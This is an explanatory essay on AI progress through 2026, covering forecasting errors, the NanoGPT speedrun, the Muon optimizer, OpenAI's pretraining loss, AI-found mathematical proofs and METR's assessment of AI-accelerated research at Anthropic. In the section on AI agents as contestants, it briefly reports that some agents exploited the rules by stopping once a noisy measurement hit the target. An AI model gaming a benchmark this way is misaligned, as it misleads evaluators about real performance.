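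One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the same people also underestimated AI on three other tests. Across all four, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. The four results are not independent, because fast progress in language models would raise scores on all of them. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and expected far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air than was built.

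The forecasters who missed the olympiad result could have read about the idea behind reasoning models, because the papers from Google and Stanford came out before the tournament began. But those papers did not show how much the idea would achieve in a large model. STaR's best results were on common-sense questions and simple arithmetic, which are much easier than olympiad problems, and more than two years later DeepSeek's first small models still showed no sign of a large gain. A forecaster who knew the idea well could still have thought gold by 2025 unlikely.

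The estimate became much easier once someone had paid for a large test. Forecasters in 2022 had no such results, but by September 2024 anyone could see o1's score on the AIME, one of the exams used to select the American math olympiad team, and graphs of how accuracy rose with compute.

On MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla had done well, the forecasters underestimated how far the existing approach would go. GPT-4o scored 88% on it in May 2024, before any reasoning model was public, so this error did not come from failing to foresee a new idea.

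## The NanoGPT speedrun, 2024 to 2026: a public record of every step

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows in unusual detail how far small improvements to an existing approach can go. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Over nearly a hundred records, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, one person's idea cut it to 6.7 seconds. Contestants publish the code and timings of every record, so anyone can see what changed.

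The model has about 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants must train it to a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. A loss of *L* means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of *e*^(−*L*), so 3.28 corresponds to about 3.8%. Contestants must use the same data, but they may change the network, the training method and the low-level code. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) puts the 2024 rental price of one such chip at about $3.44 an hour, so even a 45-minute run cost about $20.

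### Nine-tenths from modest ideas

In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records. It reported that 36 contributors had cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher went through the records with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and rated how hard each idea was to see.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
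| Shallow | Simple use of an existing tool, or a changed setting | Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or a surprising use of one from elsewhere | Giving the model extra stored numbers for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
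| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new training method |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. That may look like two-thirds of the 31-fold gain, but speedups multiply, so the fairer share is again the one on a logarithmic scale:

log 21 ÷ log 31 ≈ 0.89

By this measure, modest ideas produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain. The deep ideas and the breakthrough supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5.

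METR also asked where each idea came from.

| Origin | Speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6× | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records contained an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants spent the first eight months mostly catching up with published research, and then had to invent more themselves. This catching up makes the contest look faster than the field as a whole. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the rate he and his colleagues had found for models of this size in experiments with LSTMs and transformers.

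The ratings describe how hard it was to use an idea in the contest, which can be much easier than discovering the idea. For example, one record gained 30% in speed by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently. The switch was easy, but building the tool took skilled engineers. The 89% is therefore good evidence that a field can make a lot of progress by applying what it already knows, but weaker evidence that it can do so without deep ideas.

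Later progress was slower and came in very small steps. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every record since January 2025. Until the record time reached 67.56 seconds, only three of more than 70 improvements cut it by over 5%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) breaks one productive period into sixteen changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds.

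Some of these tricks probably work only on small models, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged. Gundlach found similar, though slightly smaller, gains in models with 1.5 billion parameters, which are still tiny by current standards. He found no innovation in the contest whose advantage clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does, but a contest this small would miss any method that helps only in enormous training runs.

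### Muon

Muon, the one idea METR rated a breakthrough, is an optimizer, the part of a training program that determines how to change the parameters. After each batch of text, backpropagation produces a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon treats the parameters between two layers as a table, or matrix, and changes them together.

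One can break any matrix of proposed changes down into simple patterns of different strengths. A few strong patterns usually dominate, so the network learns slowly from the weak ones, even if they are useful. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and then makes all the patterns about equally strong. Working out the patterns exactly would take too long. Instead, Muon shrinks the matrix until no strength exceeds 1 and applies a cheap calculation to the whole matrix five times. Each time, a pattern of strength *x* ends up with strength

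3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

Two patterns that start at 0.9 and 0.05 end at about 0.68 and 0.76, so an 18-fold difference almost disappears.

Muon first appeared in the contest's third record, in 2024, and made the record 1.35 times as fast. Jordan, who devised it, described it with six co-authors on his personal website. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method gets over 30% more out of each training example and adds less than 3% to the running time.

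Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, then adapted Muon for much larger models. According to PyTorch's documentation, Moonshot's version rescales the steps so that developers can keep the settings they tuned for AdamW, a common form of Adam. Moonshot used a further variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the contest's model. The Chinese company Zhipu also used Muon, for GLM-4.5. Essential AI, the company of transformer co-inventor Ashish Vaswani, found Muon especially good for training on large batches, according to Jordan and colleagues. PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard option. Other models probably use it too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely reveal their optimizers.

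Muon's share of the contest's total gain badly understates its value. Its 1.35-fold speedup accounts for only about 9% of the 31-fold total on a logarithmic scale. But if Muon saved the same proportion on a training run as expensive as DeepSeek-V3's, which cost $5.6 million, it would save about $1.4 million per run, far more than any upgrade that takes two seconds off a contest entry would save.

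Like AlexNet, Muon came from a few people with modest equipment and was then adopted by companies with far more compute. However, a public contest only shows inventions by people who publish, so a large lab may have found something similar earlier and kept it secret.

### What one per cent costs

Records show only the ideas that worked. To find out how much work the failures took, METR interviewed two contributors, who had set 25 records between them, and published the results in July 2026. Six of their records had taken about 142 hours in total and improved the speed by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' own. Both methods suggest that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. By April 2026, the whole contest had taken perhaps 1,650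 hours of work, worth $250,000. These figures are rough and leave out the work of developing ideas imported from outside the contest.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 over three days at Christmas, and only one, a new form of attention, worked. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But ideas here are easy to test, as they were with the Wrights' gliders, and each test takes a couple of minutes. Someone who has to train a huge model to test an idea would describe the bottleneck differently.

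The effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady after January 2025, even as the training time halved. One contributor said that good ideas became harder to find, but that better tools and intuition made up for it.

### AI agents as contestants

METR wanted these human costs so that it could compare people with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It calls its measure the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human contributors achieve the same improvement. If an agent and people would each achieve a 1% improvement for $2,500, the agent's horizon is $2,500. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but then they slow down.

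METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve the record of March 2026, which stood at 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5, with about 1% and $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if each 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

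The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the others exploited the rules, for instance by stopping as soon as a noisy measurement reached the target. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own runs.

By April 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated the ideas behind all four shallow or moderate. One system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months. In June, Recursive's AI system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

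A separate track of the contest suits agents better. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the computing company Prime Intellect, describes how the company ran two agents on this track in May. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But it had built on methods that people were publishing while it worked. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

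In August the company repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then needed 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days:

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82% of the gap

Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Most of the models came up with similar ideas, but the better ones ran their experiments more carefully, retesting borderline results and going back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The reason may lie in the models or in the contest, where few human entries are fundamentally new either. Agents were already good at the kind of work that had produced most of the contest's progress.

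### From 40 seconds to seven

Brunborg's record of 28 October 2026 broke the pattern of small steps. The usual programs left the computer's ordinary processors mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table shows which tokens tend to follow each *n*-gram, a sequence of *n* tokens. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

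Such hints help with text that appears on the web only a few times, which language models learn badly. On a few such passages in the test text, including Shylock's line "If you prick us, do we not bleed?", a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, which means it gives the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the probability is 83% to 97%. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes.

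The time fell by 83%, slightly more than the 81% reduction from all the other records since January 2025 combined. If Brunborg's idea counts as deep and every other change since March as modest, the share of modest ideas in the whole contest drops from 89% to about 64%. Since one entry could change the share that much, the 89% was less reliable than one would expect from 77 records.

By AI Impacts' measure, however, the jump is small, equal to a little under two years of progress at the average pace since January 2025. A ten-year jump at that pace would have required a cut of more than 10,000-fold, so in a field that moves this fast, a very large change can look small when measured in years.

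The leap also had precedents. Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest methods of language modelling. An earlier record cut the time by 5% with stored numbers for pairs of tokens, and the one just before Brunborg's, which cut it by 41%, used a much larger table of *n*-grams among several other changes.

It is unclear how much the idea would help a large model. The contest's model trains for only a few seconds, so a table built from 37 billion tokens gives it information from a lot of text it never trains on. A leading model has already trained on most of the text its developer could put in such a table. But large models are poor at recalling what appears only once or twice in their training data, so they might still benefit.

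METR had chosen the speedrun for its study partly because progress had been so regular. By METR's estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, Brunborg's improvement would have cost about $440,000. But earlier in 2026, Gundlach had thought it entirely possible for training to become several orders of magnitude more efficient, especially if contestants could make larger changes to the model's design. He did not say what those changes would be.

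## The largest labs in 2026: faster progress, sudden abilities and AI that does research

Every speedrun record comes with its code, but the largest labs keep most of their methods secret. Late in 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published one measure of their results. The first to appear, in November, was OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal company code held out of their training data.

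Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity, the same kind of measure as in the speedrun, so a loss of *L* again means the model gives the right token a typical probability of *e*^(−*L*).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
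| A model of 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |

These small differences compound across tokens. If the loss falls by 0.15 per token, the right 20-token line of code becomes *e*^(20 × 0.15), or about 20, times as probable.

OpenAI's staff had tested their models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once they switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, and that solutions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

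### How a sudden ability can come from smooth progress

A long proof fails if any step in it is wrong. Suppose that a proof has 500 steps and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

chance of a correct proof = *p*⁵⁰⁰

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing the proof is 0.7%. At 99.5% it is 8%, and at 99.9% it is 61%. Small improvements at every step, without any new idea, take the model from almost never finishing a proof to finishing most of them. The formula oversimplifies, because real models can go back and correct their mistakes, but it shows why an ability can appear quickly while the loss falls slowly.

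Researchers had argued about such jumps for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

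In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, the score behaves like the proof in the example above. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scores that gave no partial credit.

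*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes by their loss. On some tests, including school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, whatever their size. The threshold remained even with smoother scores.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The choice of score explains why many curves look sharp, but an all-or-nothing score is appropriate for a proof, since one false step invalidates it. A smooth score also helps forecasters only if they have already picked the right task and know roughly how accurate a model must be to do it. Few people had done that for OpenAI's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote of Pachocki's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Pachocki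 also says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels.

Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), when he published the company's loss curve in December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index of general ability.

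| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 score 22 points apart with practically the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best score. So the fall to 0.76 may not be why OpenAI's model was good at mathematics. Mowshowitz believes Pachocki's account of events but points out that everything about these models was improving at the same time. Pachocki doesn't report a fair test, which would give the same later training to two base models with different losses.

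### Seven times faster than what

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to his data, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

By AI Impacts' measure, this is a small jump. At the new pace, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old pace. OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years early, less than half of what AI Impacts required for a moderate jump.

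The old pace was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had cut the loss by 0.08 in about a year. If the loss had kept falling by even 0.06 a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached about 0.69 by November 2026, well below the 0.76 that OpenAI's mathematical model achieved. Scaling laws don't predict such a steady fall without ever faster growth in compute, but the comparison shows how much of the factor of seven comes from the plateau after GPT-4.

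OpenAI's own explanation fits this. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, gives a more detailed version. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply all the improvements it had saved up and use chips it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this backlog as the default explanation for the steep line.

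The graph may also mislead for technical reasons. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that its shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the test data are limited. One worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so a model can get a higher loss per token without being any worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the graph hides some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerates the later acceleration. The new tokenizer would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

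Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So at least one other company has moved well below the plateau at about 0.90.

### One autumn in mathematics

The strongest evidence of the models' abilities comes from mathematics, since loss curves don't measure abilities directly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI appeared in November 2026, and four other results came from the two labs that published their loss curves.

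| Date in 2026 | Result | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions | OpenAI |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 4 December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | OpenAI |

VP ≠ VNP concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas extend to larger tables. The determinant of a 50-by-50 table takes roughly 50³, or 125,000, additions and multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take more than 2⁵⁰, which is about a quadrillion. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that no method could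 close this gap. The new proofs show that the work needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI released proofs of a statement that had been open for almost half a century. This suggests that any lab with a strong enough model could have proved it. If so, which lab came first matters little except for credit, as with the three groups that measured fission neutrons in March 1939. But the shared date is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lab with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish within hours of a rival. The two labs may have found their proofs weeks apart. They also choose from the same short list of famous problems, so some coincidences are likely.

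By the end of October, anyone who had read about OpenAI's results could have forecast that another major problem would be solved within months. Predicting that it would be VP ≠ VNP, out of all the problems on the list, would have been much harder. Describing the proof in advance would have meant finding it, as Popper's argument implies.

The proofs also drew on a great deal of public human work. A committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted the Yang–Mills proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research it rests on. This fits Ogburn and Thomas's account, in which earlier work supplies the parts for a discovery. But many mathematicians had read the same papers without finding the proofs, so the models contributed more than a search of the literature.

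### Buying insight with compute

In the earlier cases, money could pay for equipment and staff but seldom for the insight itself. Langley's budget did not get him the idea of balancing an aircraft about three axes, and AlexNet did not come from Google, despite its billions. That may change if AI models can produce such insights. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and a lab with enough chips can run them all.

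In the imaginary field of 64 groups, this would raise the power *r*. *r* is probably below 1 when ideas depend on the judgement of a few people, but it is about 1 when they depend on the number of attempts. *r* would be higher still if the largest labs used models that nobody else had, as they do for at least some months before each release.

The largest labs already use most of their research compute to try things out. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. That $5 billion is about 17,000 times the published cost of training DeepSeek-R1.

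Kaplan's December post supports the view that these experiments matter more than the size of the final run. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is roughly 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large gap but much smaller than many outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithmic progress if a lab needs compute mainly to find out which methods work.

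The analogy with mathematics has a serious weakness, because a new pretraining method is harder to check than a proof. A program such as Lean can check a proof without any experiment, and OpenAI had the proof of the local smoothing conjecture in Lean one day after finding it. A pretraining method has to be tried. Testing 1,000 ideas with 10²¹ operations each takes 10²⁴ in total, about a third of the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3. At 10²³ operations each, the total is 10²⁶, more than the entire training of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A scale-dependent innovation may look unremarkable in the smaller tests.

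A thousand attempts by one model are also not independent. If they resemble each other, as the agents' ideas did in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, the last ones add very little.

Mathematics may be a special case for models in another way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a study of thousands of public models, mapped the best performance that developers could reliably get from a given amount of training compute. This limit stayed about the same over time for most tasks, but not for mathematical reasoning. It is therefore risky to assume that what happened in mathematics will soon happen elsewhere.

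### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside one lab, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

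The estimate rests mainly on the ability index that Kaplan also used. The index follows a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that combines the results of many tests, so researchers can compare models that were not given the same ones. METR calculates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company made roughly two years of progress at its former pace, so by AI Impacts' measure that progress came one year early.

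METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else added about 0.2 times.

Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Anthropic had also said that its contributors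 were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. If people write code eight times as fast but progress only doubles, other work must take up much of the time.

METR's central estimate depends on how one does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a reader who redrew METR's graph, thinks the data fit one substantial jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a milder speed-up of about 1.6 times.

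A more damaging objection is that something other than AI assistance may have caused the speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubling came only in late 2025 and looks much the same. If AI assistance caused the second doubling on top of the first, one might expect the leading lab to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each lab has sped up only once. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

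This seems to explain the start of the acceleration at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR suspects that other factors were important then. It is less convincing for the months since. METR saw internal evidence, and AI assistance improved greatly during 2026. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the 80%.

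The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Real research includes many tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as deciding what to work on. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains than the benchmarks do. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

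METR found little sign that AI was doing the most important research alone. Staff said it sped up their work mainly by assisting them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 scaling laws, summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public record is consistent with this, since the best agent in METR's speedrun test gained only about 1.5%. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

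Forecasters had mostly expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They follow the subject as closely as anyone outside the labs, and predicting the rate of progress ought to be easier than predicting a new idea.

### An avalanche in 2027?

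Pachocki's boldest forecast is that what happened in mathematics could happen in AI research. As soon as 2027, he writes, "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements". He grants that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but argues mainly that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Some of the cases above support this. Only one team entered a deep neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, although the parts were available, and for two years developers followed poor advice on how large to make their models.

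Convincing people that deep networks worked took ImageNet and a year of adjustments, and correcting the advice on model size took more than 400 training runs. An AI that had either idea would still have needed to run the experiments. It might choose them better and run many at once, so the delay could shrink from years to months, but probably not to the time a Slack conversation takes.

Much of the recent progress in pretraining also seems to have come from better data rather than fundamental ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of model recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts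 for about two-thirds of the gain. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, so they would have missed much of the benefit of any innovation that works better at larger scale. If the pattern holds in large models, though, an AI could speed up pretraining a great deal just by filtering text more carefully, without making many fundamental advances.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. OpenAI's plans are a little more cautious than Pachocki's forecast. The company's target for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028, so an avalanche in 2027 would have to begin before OpenAI expects to have the system most likely to cause it.

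If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76 in November 2026, it would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in the spring of 2027 and reach about 0.59 by the end of the year. At the pace before 2026, it would not enter the window until the second half of 2029. Reaching 0.70 in 2027 would therefore only continue the recent trend, which makes it a weak test of the forecast. A better test is how the rate of decline changes during 2027. If gw is right that OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the decline should slow as the backlog runs out. If AI is finding new methods, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster, at least until it approaches the unknown floor set by the unpredictability of the code itself.

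A better test would be the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, such as 0.76. A lab can lower its loss by buying more chips, but it can reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute only by improving its methods or data. Faster improvement in 2027 seems likely, and a burst of fundamental ideas seems possible but unproven. Models have produced such ideas in mathematics when the results were easy to check, but nobody has yet shown that they can do the same for pretraining. If a lab does manage it, outsiders may not learn what the ideas were. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that explaining exactly what is driving its speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster.

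## New companies founded on a missing idea, 2024 to 2026

Several researchers who built today's methods have left large companies because they think those methods lack something. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind, and Jerry Tworek, who had worked on reasoning models, left OpenAI. Each has founded what investors call a neolab, a company that does research first and products later. If one of them makes a breakthrough as important as the transformer, claim 4 is wrong, at least in its simple form.

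| Company | Founder | Money raised | Last known valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Sutskever | $7–8 billion | $32 billion |
| AMI Labs | LeCun | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the investment |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Core Automation | Tworek | $100 million | $1 billion |

These companies are small only in comparison with OpenAI or Google. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, while Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* repeats The Economist's figure of $8 billion. Either sum is more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Most of SSI's funding came from the chipmaker Nvidia, which did not disclose the amount, though Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict.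 The figures for AMI come from HackerNoon, those for Ineffable from *DeepMind’s David Silver just raised $1.1B to build an AI*, and those for Core Automation from Sacra's *Core Automation*.

Estimates of the group's size vary with the definition. The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, with $23 billion between them, and found that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024.

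### Sutskever and the better student

Sutskever's argument for an "age of research" is partly about investment. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could add compute and data in the right proportions and expect a better model, whereas research may produce nothing. But text for pretraining is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

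He thinks models mainly lack the ability to generalise, meaning to do well on problems unlike those they trained on. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and says that models resemble the first. People can learn programming and mathematics, which evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for, so he suspects that human learning itself works better than the way models learn.

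The interview's one technical hint is about value functions, which estimate the chance of success from the current position. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. DeepSeek-R1 learned only from whether its final answer was correct, and a model trained that way can write a thousand steps in a hopeless direction before it gets any feedback. DeepSeek had little success scoring intermediate steps, but Sutskever thinks neural networks can learn to do it. He refused to explain how he would improve generalisation, so SSI's method may have little to do with value functions.

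SSI guards its work closely. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb". Job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. The company had about 20 employees then and more than 50 by August 2026.

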